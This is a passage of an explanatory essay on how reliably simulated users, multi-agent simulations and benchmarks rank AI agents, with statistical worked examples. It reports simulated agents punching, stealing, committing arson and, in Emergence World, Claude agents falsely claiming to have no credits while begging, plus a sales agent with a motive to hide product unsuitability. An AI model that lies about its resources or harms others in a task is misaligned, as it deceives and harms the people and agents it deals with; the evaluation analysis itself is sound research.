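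The researchers' own method detected the favouritism by comparing the simulated ranking with one based on real users' reactions. But it did barely better than chance when only a tenth of the conversations were biased, and it could be expected to do well because the same team designed both the faults and the detector. Their test of six simulated users on 351 real work sessions was less circular. It found that the simulated user whose ranking of agents best matched real users' reactions was not the one that behaved most like real users.

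### Testing the same changes with simulated and real people

Buyers also have to choose between versions of one system. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the same changes to an AI agent in 2,000 simulated conversations and with 290 people. In two scenarios, the agent was a hiring manager negotiating salary and start date. In the other three, it had a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product didn't suit the customer. They varied the agent's warmth, expertise, adaptability and ability to infer what the other person was thinking, and whether it showed its private reasoning. In the simulations, GPT-4o played both sides, and they also varied how extraverted and agreeable the simulated person was.

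In the simulated hiring negotiations, the simulated person's personality had the largest effect, and changes to the agent made little difference. With real people, changes to the agent mattered most, particularly whether it showed its reasoning. The difference is probably due partly to who took part. Half of the simulated people had been told to be disagreeable, but 265 of the 290 real people were highly agreeable, so the study could hardly detect an effect of disagreeableness among them.

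The sales scenario is harder to dismiss because the change was to the agent. When the agent showed its reasoning to simulated customers, a model judge rated it less truthful and thought the customers had learned less. With real customers, both ratings went up. A company relying on the simulation would therefore have hidden the reasoning, even though tests with real people, scored by the same judge, favored showing it. In the equation above, $d_m$ differed between the two versions of the agent by enough to reverse the result.

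The customers considered the agent less truthful when they could see its reasoning, so the company might have hidden the reasoning if it had asked them instead. Simulations and people broadly agreed in another scenario, where a health organisation's agent had a motive to play down travel restrictions. Cohen and colleagues did not run significance tests on individual effects, and all the simulations used one model family, so the reversal in the sales scenario needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as typical.

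### Keeping simulated users and adding a check with people

None of these teams wants to abandon simulated users, which have strong practical advantages. In Dou and colleagues' study, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending on the task, while one with a simulated user cost at most 17 cents. A company can also test every model with the same simulated customers and repeat the test whenever it changes its software. People vary more, and they can't repeat a conversation as if the first one had never happened. With simulated users, Dou and colleagues could compare 18 models, twice as many as they had tested with people.

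Simulated users may also improve. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, at every model size tested, specially trained models' ratings of the SimulatorArena conversations were closer to people's ratings than those of models given only a prompt. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how assistants looked considerably worse when tested with models trained on real users' messages than with ordinary simulated users. But a lower score isn't necessarily more realistic. The four specialised models in the User-Sim Index study also lowered the agent's success rate, to below its rate with people, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this happened because the models followed the role-play instructions poorly.

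They advise comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. The kettle shop could use simulated customers to narrow ten models to two, then recruit people to try both. Each person would try two different scenarios, one with each model, in random order and without knowing which model was which. Across all participants, the shop should test both models on the same scenarios, including some claims that the policy forbids, and the participants should resemble its customers in age and dialect.

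The shop should check whether each conversation ended with the right refund, as well as asking whether the person was happy. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people read 150 conversations. The customer's task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the readers considered satisfactory and in 57.3% of all 150, so the readers' satisfaction was almost useless for judging whether the task had succeeded.

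A small sample can settle only large questions. If both models succeed at a rate of about *p*, and each has *n* conversations with people, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate of 65% and 100 conversations per model, the margin of error on the difference between two models is 13 points. At $6 each, these 200 conversations would cost about $1,200. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 conversations per model and cost $8,400. Giving both models the same scenarios narrows the margin somewhat, because some of the variation comes from the scenarios.

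Suppose model A led by 20 points with simulated customers but trails by 3 with people. Given the margin of error, its true result with people could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points behind to 10 ahead. A real lead of 20 points is therefore very unlikely, and the shop should stop using that simulation to choose between these two models. If A had led by only 4 points in the simulation, the same check could neither confirm nor refute the lead, and the shop might do better to choose the cheaper model.

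The transcripts are useful even when the numbers are inconclusive. If people keep sending a tracking number when the agent needs an order number, the shop can add that mistake to its simulated customer's script. It should then test the new script against a different group of people, because agreement with the people whose conversations shaped it would prove little. All of these participants are still acting, though, and someone paid to pretend that a kettle leaks may give up sooner, or stay calmer, than a customer who stands to lose $80.

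## Repeating the simulation: how much one run shows

If the kettle shop repeated a comparison with the same scenarios, chance differences in wording would change the scores a little. In a six-turn refund conversation, these differences often don't affect the result. But when ten agents share an artificial town for two weeks, one punch on the first evening can start a feud that affects the rest of the simulation.

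In May 2026, the news covered a simulation of this kind by Emergence AI, a startup that sells AI to businesses. The company had filled copies of a simulated town with different models, and some copies ended in arson and mass death. News stories presented the results as a ranking of the models, although the researchers had said the study wasn't designed to provide one.

### Five towns that differed only in the model

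In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each agent was a language model with a name, a role such as explorer or conflict mediator, a lasting memory and more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, writing and voting. The towns had the same map, roles, rules, weather and news. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten agents in one town, and the fifth town mixed the four models.

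The agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. At the town hall, agents could propose new laws, which needed 70% approval. They also had tools for punching, stealing and arson, all labelled as illegal or criminal in the tool descriptions.

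The crime totals below come from a blog post about the study, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*. They count successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The proposal counts and voting percentages come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
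| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 2 | No votes cast |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |

Gizmodo took the percentages for the share of proposals that passed, but Akkil and colleagues define them as the share of individual votes in favour. The Claude agents cast 332 votes. According to the blog post, that was the highest participation of any town, but according to the paper, the mixed town had the highest. All the agents had instructions not to vote for everything, but the Claude agents voted in favour almost every time.

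### Reading the crime counts

GPT-5-mini's town had only two crimes, but this is little evidence of rule-following because its agents did very little of anything. They didn't keep up their energy, and they never voted on either of the two proposals. They broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, about as often as the Grok agents did in the mixed town, yet a ranking by number of crimes would put them just behind Claude's agents.

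The Grok and Gemini towns had similar crime rates, and the big difference between them is that all the Grok agents died. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes and Gemini's committed 683, but as Gizmodo pointed out, the Grok town lasted only four days. Ten agents over four days make at most 40 agent-days, so the Grok agents averaged at least about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Gemini agents also averaged about 4.6, over 150 agent-days.

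The totals also depend on how crimes are counted. Emergence AI reported 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. A model judge that read every logged action in the same run flagged 600, because it also counted failed attempts, mentions of crimes in agents' notes, and suspected lies.

Claude's town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed fraud. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the town's records and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent claimed to have no credits, usually while begging for some, when it still had credits to spend. They confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. But a plea to five neighbours counted as five cases, and Claude's town had far more time to accumulate them. The rates per agent per day were similar, at 0.12 in Claude's town and at least 0.10 in Grok's.

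It's also unclear how closely these counts relate to the rule-following a help desk needs. A model's crime count partly reflects how it handled contradictory instructions. Agents needed influence, and their instructions listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to gain it, but also said that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role recommended "physical confrontations".

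### The Claude agent that retaliated

The mixed town had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. On day 10, after a Gemini agent called Flora had set fire to Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role committed none in 1,826 actions.

The counts alone don't show that the mixed town changed how Kade behaved. All three violations belong to one episode, and an agent that averages one such episode per 4,122 actions would have none in 1,826 actions about 64% of the time ($e^{-1826/4122} \approx 0.64$). The circumstances are better evidence of a change. Nobody committed arson in Claude's town, so no agent there had to respond to it. The count of zero is therefore little evidence of what Claude does when somebody burns its house down, and it would be a mistake to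 treat that count as a fixed property of the model.

Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its neighbours. But retaliating against an arsonist isn't quite the same as learning to steal, and Lovely lived in the same town without committing any violations.

A similar problem affects the result for Grok. Its agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But the first figure averages over ten roles and the second over three. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of that town's 237 violations, and the third committed only three, so agents with the same model and the same neighbours can behave very differently. Comparing Grok agents in the same roles would rule out the difference in roles as a reason for the gap.

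The paper also notes that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and suggests saturation or growing restraint as explanations. According to the blog post, seven of the ten agents had died by then, which alone may explain the levelling off.

### The authors' limits and the headlines

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration "several times" and report one representative run. The numbers varied between runs, they write, but each town's overall behaviour was consistent. They make no statistical claims about which model is better and describe their observations as illustrations, not as evidence of what the models cause. To save money, they used the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of three of the models, and they warn that flagship models might behave differently. According to an appendix, the Grok version doesn't reason before it acts.

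Little of this reached the public. Angelo (2026) reported the study for Fortune in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The headline called Claude "the safest", and the article did not mention that the figures came from one run per town. Live Science was more cautious in *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, asking in the headline whether the agents would do the same in the real world. It also reported the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the Grok town were punching each other within hours of the start.

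The claim that repeated runs were consistent matters more than anything in the results table because it is the only evidence that the differences would recur. But the paper doesn't give the number of runs or the range of results, and its labels for the towns' outcomes are loose. It defines "collapse" as fewer than half the agents still operating before the end, which describes the GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town as well as Grok's. Yet the authors labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population. It's hard to know whether they would have called the results consistent if a second GPT-5-mini town had kept six agents alive.

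Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a smaller, faster version of the town and ran it three times with the same settings. Each run used a newer Grok model and lasted three simulated days, with no enforcement of the rules. The number of crimes per run ranged from 0 to 33.

A few more runs would go a long way where the difference between models is large. Suppose two models have *k* runs each and the choice of model makes no difference. Leaving ties aside, the chance that every run of the first has fewer crimes than every run of the second is

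$$\frac{(k!)^2}{(2k)!}$$

If two models don't differ in how peaceful their towns tend to be, all of one model's runs could still turn out more peaceful than all of the other's by luck. For a given model, the chance of this is 1 in 2 with one run each, 1 in 20 with three and 1 in 252 with five. If "several" means at least three runs each, and Claude's towns were always peaceful and Grok's always violent, the contrast between those two models in this town is probably real. That result doesn't establish the order of Gemini and Grok or the size of any of the gaps.

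### Why ten agents in one town are one observation

Each town is one test of its model rather than ten, because its ten agents react to one another. On the first evening in the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor at 18:25, and Anchor punched back. Just over an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then robbed it, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. If Blackbox had gone to the library instead, that evening might have passed quietly, and perhaps the following days too.

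Statisticians have a formula for how much information such a group contains. If the correlation between two agents in the same town is *ρ*, then *m* agents are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten agents who ignore each other, *ρ* is 0 and the answer is 10. With a correlation of 0.5 the answer is 1.8, and if they all rise and fall together it is 1.

One town per model is not enough to estimate *ρ*. The ten Grok agents may have behaved alike because they all ran on Grok or because they all lived through the same fights, and telling these explanations apart would take at least a second Grok town. For predicting how another town with the same model would behave, each town counts as one observation. The study as reported therefore has five observations, each under a different condition.

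Five towns provide very little support for the paper's broader conclusions. Akkil and colleagues write that the outcomes cluster in a few distinct types instead of spreading out along a scale, but each of the five towns received a different label. They also think it may be possible to predict a town's fate from its first week. This is plausible, but to test it they would need to make predictions about towns whose fate they don't already know.

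One run is more useful for showing that something can happen than for showing how often it happens. GPT-5-mini's town shows that ten agents with that model can all run out of energy within a week under these instructions, and a company planning something similar would want to find out why. The survival of Claude's town doesn't show that Claude agents can't all run out of energy too. Even if only one Claude town in twenty survived, a single run would still have a 5% chance of surviving. Ten surviving towns out of ten would be much better evidence, since that would happen less than 5% of the time if the true survival rate were below about 74%.

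### The margin of error on a lead

Fifty separate refund conversations do count as fifty observations, provided that the agent starts each one afresh and doesn't remember the last customer. The earlier formula for the margin of error assumed that both models succeed at about the same rate. More generally, if models A and B have success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ on $n_A$ and $n_B$ separate tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is

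$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

and the 95% margin of error is again about 1.96 times that.

Suppose model A completes 72% of 50 tasks and model B completes 68% of another 50. (Fifty is a realistic number, as it is the size of τ-bench's airline test.) The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{50} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{50}} \approx 0.092$$

so the margin is about 18 points. Model A is 4 points ahead on paper, but its true lead could plausibly be anything from −14 to +22 points.

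The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A 4-point margin takes about 1,000 tasks per model. With that many, a model with a true lead of 4 points would score outside the margin only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead, the shop would need about 2,050 tasks per model. If running them would cost more than the lead is worth, the shop may as well choose on price.

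### Giving both models the same tasks

The shop can narrow the margin considerably by giving both models the same 50 tasks, because neither can then get more of the hard ones by luck.

Suppose the 50 shared tasks turn out like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 32 | 4 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 12 |

Model A still has 36 successes (72%) and model B still has 34 (68%). But the models agree on 44 tasks, so the comparison depends on the other six. If *a* is the number of tasks on which only A succeeds and *b* the number on which only B does, the standard error is

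$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Here that comes to 0.049, which gives a margin of about 9.5 points instead of 18. If the models' results kept differing on the same share of tasks, reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 280 tasks instead of 1,000.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends McNemar's test for comparisons like this. The test uses only the tasks on which the models disagree, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven. Here the split is 4 to 2. Six tosses come out at least that uneven 69% of the time, so the shop still has no good reason to prefer A.

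Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the margin of error less if they fail on different tasks. If only A succeeded on 12 tasks and only B on 10, their totals would be the same as before, but the margin of error would be back to about 18 points. The benchmark's average scores don't show which of these cases applies, so the shop needs the results for each task.

The five towns in Emergence World also shared a map, roles and starting conditions, so differences in those can't explain why Grok's town collapsed and Claude's didn't. Chance events after the start, such as which agents met, could still have affected the outcome.

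### More tasks or more attempts

Running the same tasks again makes a score more reliable, but by less than one might expect. Mustahsan and colleagues gave GPT-5, with web search, 86 medium-difficulty questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions take several steps of research and calculation. The model attempted each question 64 times and was right in 54.2% of the 5,504 attempts. The margin of error was 9.3 points, whereas it would have been 1.3 points if all the attempts had been independent.

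It was so much wider because the 64 attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together. They give a very precise idea of how GPT-5 does on those 86 questions and almost no extra information about other questions. With *n* tasks and *T* attempts at each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the last term. By this formula, a single attempt at each of the 86 questions would have given a margin of about 10.6 points, so running the test 64 times as often bought an improvement of little more than one point.

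Adding new tasks reduces the error from both differences between tasks and differences between attempts at the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 attempts, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten. Repeats are more useful when two models take the same tasks, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out, and they are essential for finding out whether an agent succeeds every time.

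### Intraclass correlation

To summarise how the two sources of variation compare, Mustahsan and colleagues borrowed a statistic from psychology and medicine. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of all variation that lies between groups and not within them:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

In their study, each group is the set of repeated attempts at one task. For example, two agents might each attempt three refund scenarios many times. The first always succeeds on two and always fails on the third, while the second succeeds two-thirds of the time on every scenario. Both average 67%, but the ICC is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The shop could make the first agent safe by sending cases like the third scenario to a person, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

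Mustahsan and colleagues found ICC values from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the model and the test. They take a higher ICC to mean a more consistent agent, and argue that a gain in accuracy can be trusted only if the ICC also rises. Their figures for the hardest GAIA questions show a problem with that rule. The variation between attempts in this table is calculated from the other two measures.

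| Model, with web search | Accuracy | Variation between questions | Variation between attempts | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

GPT-5's ICC is twice GPT-4o's, but its results varied more than twice as much from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o was consistent in the sense that it got nearly every question wrong nearly every time. Its ICC is low because its success rate differed so little from question to question. An agent that succeeded on 95% of attempts at every task would have an ICC of 0, even though it would be very useful to a help desk. The variation between attempts is worth reporting separately, alongside accuracy.

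The number of attempts also affects the estimate. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64, because with few attempts some of the luck looks like a difference between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

These values were calculated with tasks as the groups, so they don't show how reliably a test separates one model from another. Someone choosing a model needs the same calculation with models as the groups and complete runs as the repeats. A value near 1 would then mean that runs of the same model resemble each other and differ from runs of other models in that simulation, though the models might rank differently in another one. Outsiders can't calculate this value for Emergence World because Akkil and colleagues released logs only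 for the representative runs, which leaves the variation within each model unknown.

A company that runs its own tests can measure that variation. Suppose the kettle shop simulates a week in which five agents share an inbox and a stockroom. Model A averages 8 wrong parcels a week and model B averages 12, and the standard deviation between runs of the same model is 5. With three runs of each model, the 95% margin on the difference is about 11 parcels, partly because three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. With twelve runs of each, the margin is about 4. If the shop can't afford 24 simulated weeks, and the job doesn't depend on agents working together, a few hundred short conversations would probably be a better use of the money.

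## Testing whether a ranking holds in other simulations

A hundred more runs of Emergence World would show how reliably Claude's agents keep the peace in that town, but every run would use the same map, roles and rules. The kettle shop has the same problem if model A sends fewer wrong parcels in the shop's simulated week. Model A might still do worse than the other model in a simulated recall, and repeating the week wouldn't show this. The shop has to test both models in other simulations to see whether the order stays the same.

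### Assessment centres

Employers have used simulations like these to assess people for decades. In an assessment centre, job candidates spend a day or so on simulated work. They might answer a backlog of urgent messages, lead a group discussion and calm an actor who plays an angry employee. After each exercise, assessors rate every candidate on traits such as sensitivity, planning and decisiveness. If sensitivity is a lasting trait, the candidates who show the most sensitivity in the discussion should also show the most with the angry employee.

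Ratings of the same trait often don't agree across exercises. In 1982, the psychologists Paul Sackett and George Dreher analysed ratings of candidates from three organisations. In two of them, ratings of the same trait in different exercises barely correlated, while ratings of different traits in the same exercise correlated much more strongly. For example, a candidate who impressed the assessors in a discussion tended to get good marks for every trait rated in that exercise.

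Sackett and Dreher found this with a table that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. The table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, shows the correlation between every pair of scores when researchers measure several traits by several methods. Campbell and Fiske argued that scores for one trait should correlate across methods, and should do so more strongly than scores for different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method. If they don't, the scores probably reflect the method more than the trait.

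Psychologists still dispute what the matrix shows about assessment centres. Assessors may form one overall impression of a candidate in each exercise and let it influence all their ratings. Charles Lance argued in 2008 that the ratings are mostly accurate, because people really perform differently in different situations. In 2014, Nathan Kuncel and Sackett argued that the problem shrinks once assessors average each trait over all the exercises, since the effects of individual exercises partly cancel out. Much of what remains after averaging, though, is how good a candidate is in general.

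Lance's explanation would be harder for someone choosing a model to deal with. A better judge can fix ratings that depend on an overall impression, but better judging won't help if models really do behave differently in different situations. The buyer would then need to test more situations.

### Building the matrix for language models

With models, simulations replace the exercises. Suppose the kettle shop scores 20 models on empathy and rule-following, once at a simulated refund desk and once in a simulated recall, and correlates each pair of scores across the models. In these invented results, the diagonal shows each score's reliability over repeated runs.

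| | Empathy, refunds | Rules, refunds | Empathy, recall | Rules, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, refunds | 0.90 | | | |
| Rules, refunds | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Empathy, recall | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.88 | |
| Rules, recall | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Empathy scores at the refund desk and in the recall correlate at only 0.25, and rule-following scores at 0.30. Within each simulation, empathy and rule-following correlate more strongly, at 0.70 at the refund desk and 0.65 in the recall. A model's empathy score at the refund desk therefore predicts its rule-following score there much better than it predicts its empathy score in the recall.

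Noisy scores could also produce a low correlation between simulations. Dividing by the reliabilities gives a rough idea of what the correlation would be without the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

For the empathy scores, the corrected correlation is 0.25 / √(0.90 × 0.88), or 0.28, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement. If both reliabilities had been 0.40, the corrected correlation would have been 0.63, and the shop would have needed to run more conversations before concluding anything.

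The high correlations within each simulation may come from grading bias or technical faults. One model judge may have graded both qualities and given polite models higher scores on each, or a garbled tool call may have ended some conversations early and lowered a model's scores on both. The shop can test the first explanation by using a separate judge for each quality. If the 0.70 correlation then falls sharply, much of it came from sharing a judge.

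The matrix needs many models. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.62. With five, the interval is −0.81 to 0.93, which excludes few possible values.

Testing models that differ widely in general strength can also mislead, because those differences can make scores agree across simulations whether or not the simulations measure empathy, just as they can between games and office work. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns argues that the usual statistical methods handle this badly. Factor analysis explains many benchmark scores with a few underlying abilities and allows for measurement error, but it ignores model size, so the abilities it finds often just reflect size. Scaling laws predict scores from size but ignore measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

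Kearns combines the two approaches by assuming that a model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the combination fitted the data better than factor analysis after allowing for complexity, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws. But the leaderboard consists of question-and-answer tests, and developers seldom publish the size of their commercial models. The shop could more easily restrict the matrix to models of similar general strength, which are probably the ones it is choosing between.

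### Generalisability theory

Cronbach, who had helped to define construct validity, later worked with colleagues on generalisability theory, which turns this problem into a calculation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) describes the theory as a way to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The shop therefore has to decide which conditions it would accept as equivalent. These might be other refund desks with different customers, or any office work, and rankings are likely to hold less well over the wider range.

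The theory splits the variation in scores into parts. Some models do better than others on average across simulations, and $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of those lasting differences. Some models do unusually well or badly in a particular simulation, which gives the model-by-simulation variance $\sigma_{ms}^2$. Everything else, including luck and the match between a model and a particular task, goes into a residual variance $\sigma_e^2$. With $n_s$ simulations and $n_t$ tasks in each, the generalisability coefficient is

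$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{ms}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_s n_t}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. The difficulty of a simulation doesn't appear because a hard simulation lowers every model's score and leaves the order alone. (It would matter if the shop required a fixed score, such as 90%.)

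Suppose the model variance is 1, the model-by-simulation variance is 1.5 and the residual variance is 10.

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation, 100 tasks | 1 / (1 + 1.5 + 0.1) | 0.38 |
| One simulation, endless tasks | 1 / (1 + 1.5) | 0.40 |
| Five simulations, 20 tasks each | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.1) | 0.71 |

Adding tasks reduces only the last term, which is already small with 100 tasks. Spreading those 100 tasks over five simulations also divides the 1.5 by five.

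A ranking with a coefficient of 0.38 is still somewhat useful. If the effects follow bell curves and the shop compares two models at random, the model that leads in the single simulation will also be better on average across simulations about 71% of the time. With five simulations, this rises to 82%.

The coefficient also depends on what the shop wants to claim. If it cares only about this simulation, it wants to include a model's particular strength there, so the 1.5 also counts in the numerator. The coefficient for the same 100 tasks is then 2.5 / 2.6, or 0.96. A developer could truthfully report 0.96 for a benchmark whose ranking would often change in another simulation.

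Tests of whether a ranking holds should also vary the model that does the judging. Kishore shows why with artificial data in which three language models grade 120 written requests, using four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated grades from one judge with one wording agreed at about 0.93. But when Kishore counted the choice of judge and wording as sources of error, a single grade had a reliability coefficient of 0.74. Five grades from the same judge and wording raised it to 0.78, while four grades from two judges, each using two wordings, raised it to 0.88.

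Kishore had given all the judges a bias towards longer answers, but none of these figures showed it. Because the judges shared the bias, its effect looked like a real difference between the answers and raised the coefficient. Five simulations that all rewarded long replies would likewise agree on a ranking without measuring empathy.

### Twenty-two agent benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks came from Princeton HAL's leaderboard and include τ-bench's airline tasks and tests of coding, scientific computing and web browsing. The other 13 came from a collection called the Harbor Index. The data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

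The researchers treated scaffolds much as the example above treats simulations. A model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another, and that counts as error for anyone who wants to rank the models themselves. For someone who will deploy a model in the same scaffold, it counts as a real difference. These are the results for the Princeton benchmarks:

| Question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Would model-and-scaffold pairs keep their order on new tasks from the same benchmark? | 0.935 to 0.994 |
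| Would models keep their order in other scaffolds and on new tasks from the same benchmark? | 0.148 to 0.841 |
| Would two scaffolds rank the models alike on the same tasks? | 0.151 to 0.852 |
| Would models keep their order across different benchmarks, judging from one? | about 0.44 |
| Would they, judging from all nine with the same total number of tasks? | about 0.75 |

In the first three rows, each range runs from the least reliable benchmark to the most reliable. A leaderboard that ranks complete systems very well can therefore still be a poor guide to the models inside them. A company that plans to put the winning model into its own software needs the figures in the second row, which are much less reassuring than those in the first.

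Adding tasks to a benchmark barely improves the reliability of its model ranking. With the scaffolds in the data, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Only two of the nine benchmarks could reach a reliability above 0.75 by adding tasks alone.

Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are rough. For Online-Mind2Web, agreement between scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. The general conclusion that scaffolds can reorder models is safer than the exact figure for any one benchmark.

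Pooling benchmarks helps much more, for the same reason that five simulations are better than one in the invented example. The full set of Princeton runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which separated models most clearly, increased the uncertainty more than removing any other benchmark.

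These are projections from a statistical model, but the team also checked its ranking against four benchmarks it had left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models come in the same order. The adjusted ranking averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the Princeton scores. If there were no ties, about 89% of pairs would be in the same order, compared with 73%. The comparisons involved only 6 to 20 models each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Many neighbouring models in the adjusted ranking also had close to even odds of being in the wrong order, so this evidence doesn't justify paying more for the fourth-placed model than for the fifth.

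All of these results concern whether agents completed tasks. The study did not measure empathy, and a model's consistency at coding is weak evidence that it will be consistently kind.

### Models' regard for one another in seven settings

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, Anthropic, November 2026) tested the same five models in seven quite different simulations, which few studies of empathy have done. It measured whether the models act considerately towards other models. The paper calls this welfare regard, meaning a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake. It measured only behaviour that looks like regard, and makes no claim about what causes it.

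The models were Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the results from six settings as percentages. Most of these results come from about 100 sessions per model.

| Setting and behaviour counted | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computers: own jobs given up for another agent | 19 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Software testing: gave the other agent some capacity | 36 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
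| Purchasing: gave the other agent enough money for its list | 26 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Managing: comforted a subordinate after abusive reviews | 69 | 16 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Monitoring: stepped in when one agent abused another | 68 | 24 | 62 | 97 | 56 |
| Forum: comforted or praised a struggling agent | 15 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Forum: offered the struggling agent help | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 | 12 |

In the seventh setting, a user asked the models to design experiments that might distress another model. Claude declined or built in some protection for that model in 56% of cases, GPT in 36%, and Kimi in 20%. Gemini almost never did either.

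No single ranking held across all the settings. Claude came first in three, including purchasing, and last in software testing, where the other four models gave at least twice as often. The rank correlation between purchasing and software testing is −0.8. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would be at least that opposed about 7% of the time, so the exact figure means little. But across all six settings in the table, using comfort as the measure for the forum, the average rank correlation is about −0.1, so knowing a model's rank in one setting would have been almost no help in guessing its rank in another.

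Cassel and colleagues also report an average of nine measures, on which Claude leads with 38% and the others have 27% to 32%. That lead depends on the experiment-design setting, which supplies two of the nine. Averaging the seven measures in the table puts Gemini first with 38%, followed by Kimi with 36%, Grok and Claude with 34% each, and GPT with 24%. Both averages are correct, but which model looks most considerate depends on which one a reader sees.

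The results also look a little like those from the assessment centres. Comforting and offering help are different behaviours, but on the forum they rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.87). The three settings that involve sharing resources measure much the same behaviour, but the pairwise correlations between their rankings are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.8. Rankings for comforting are more consistent, with a correlation of 0.6 between managing and the forum.

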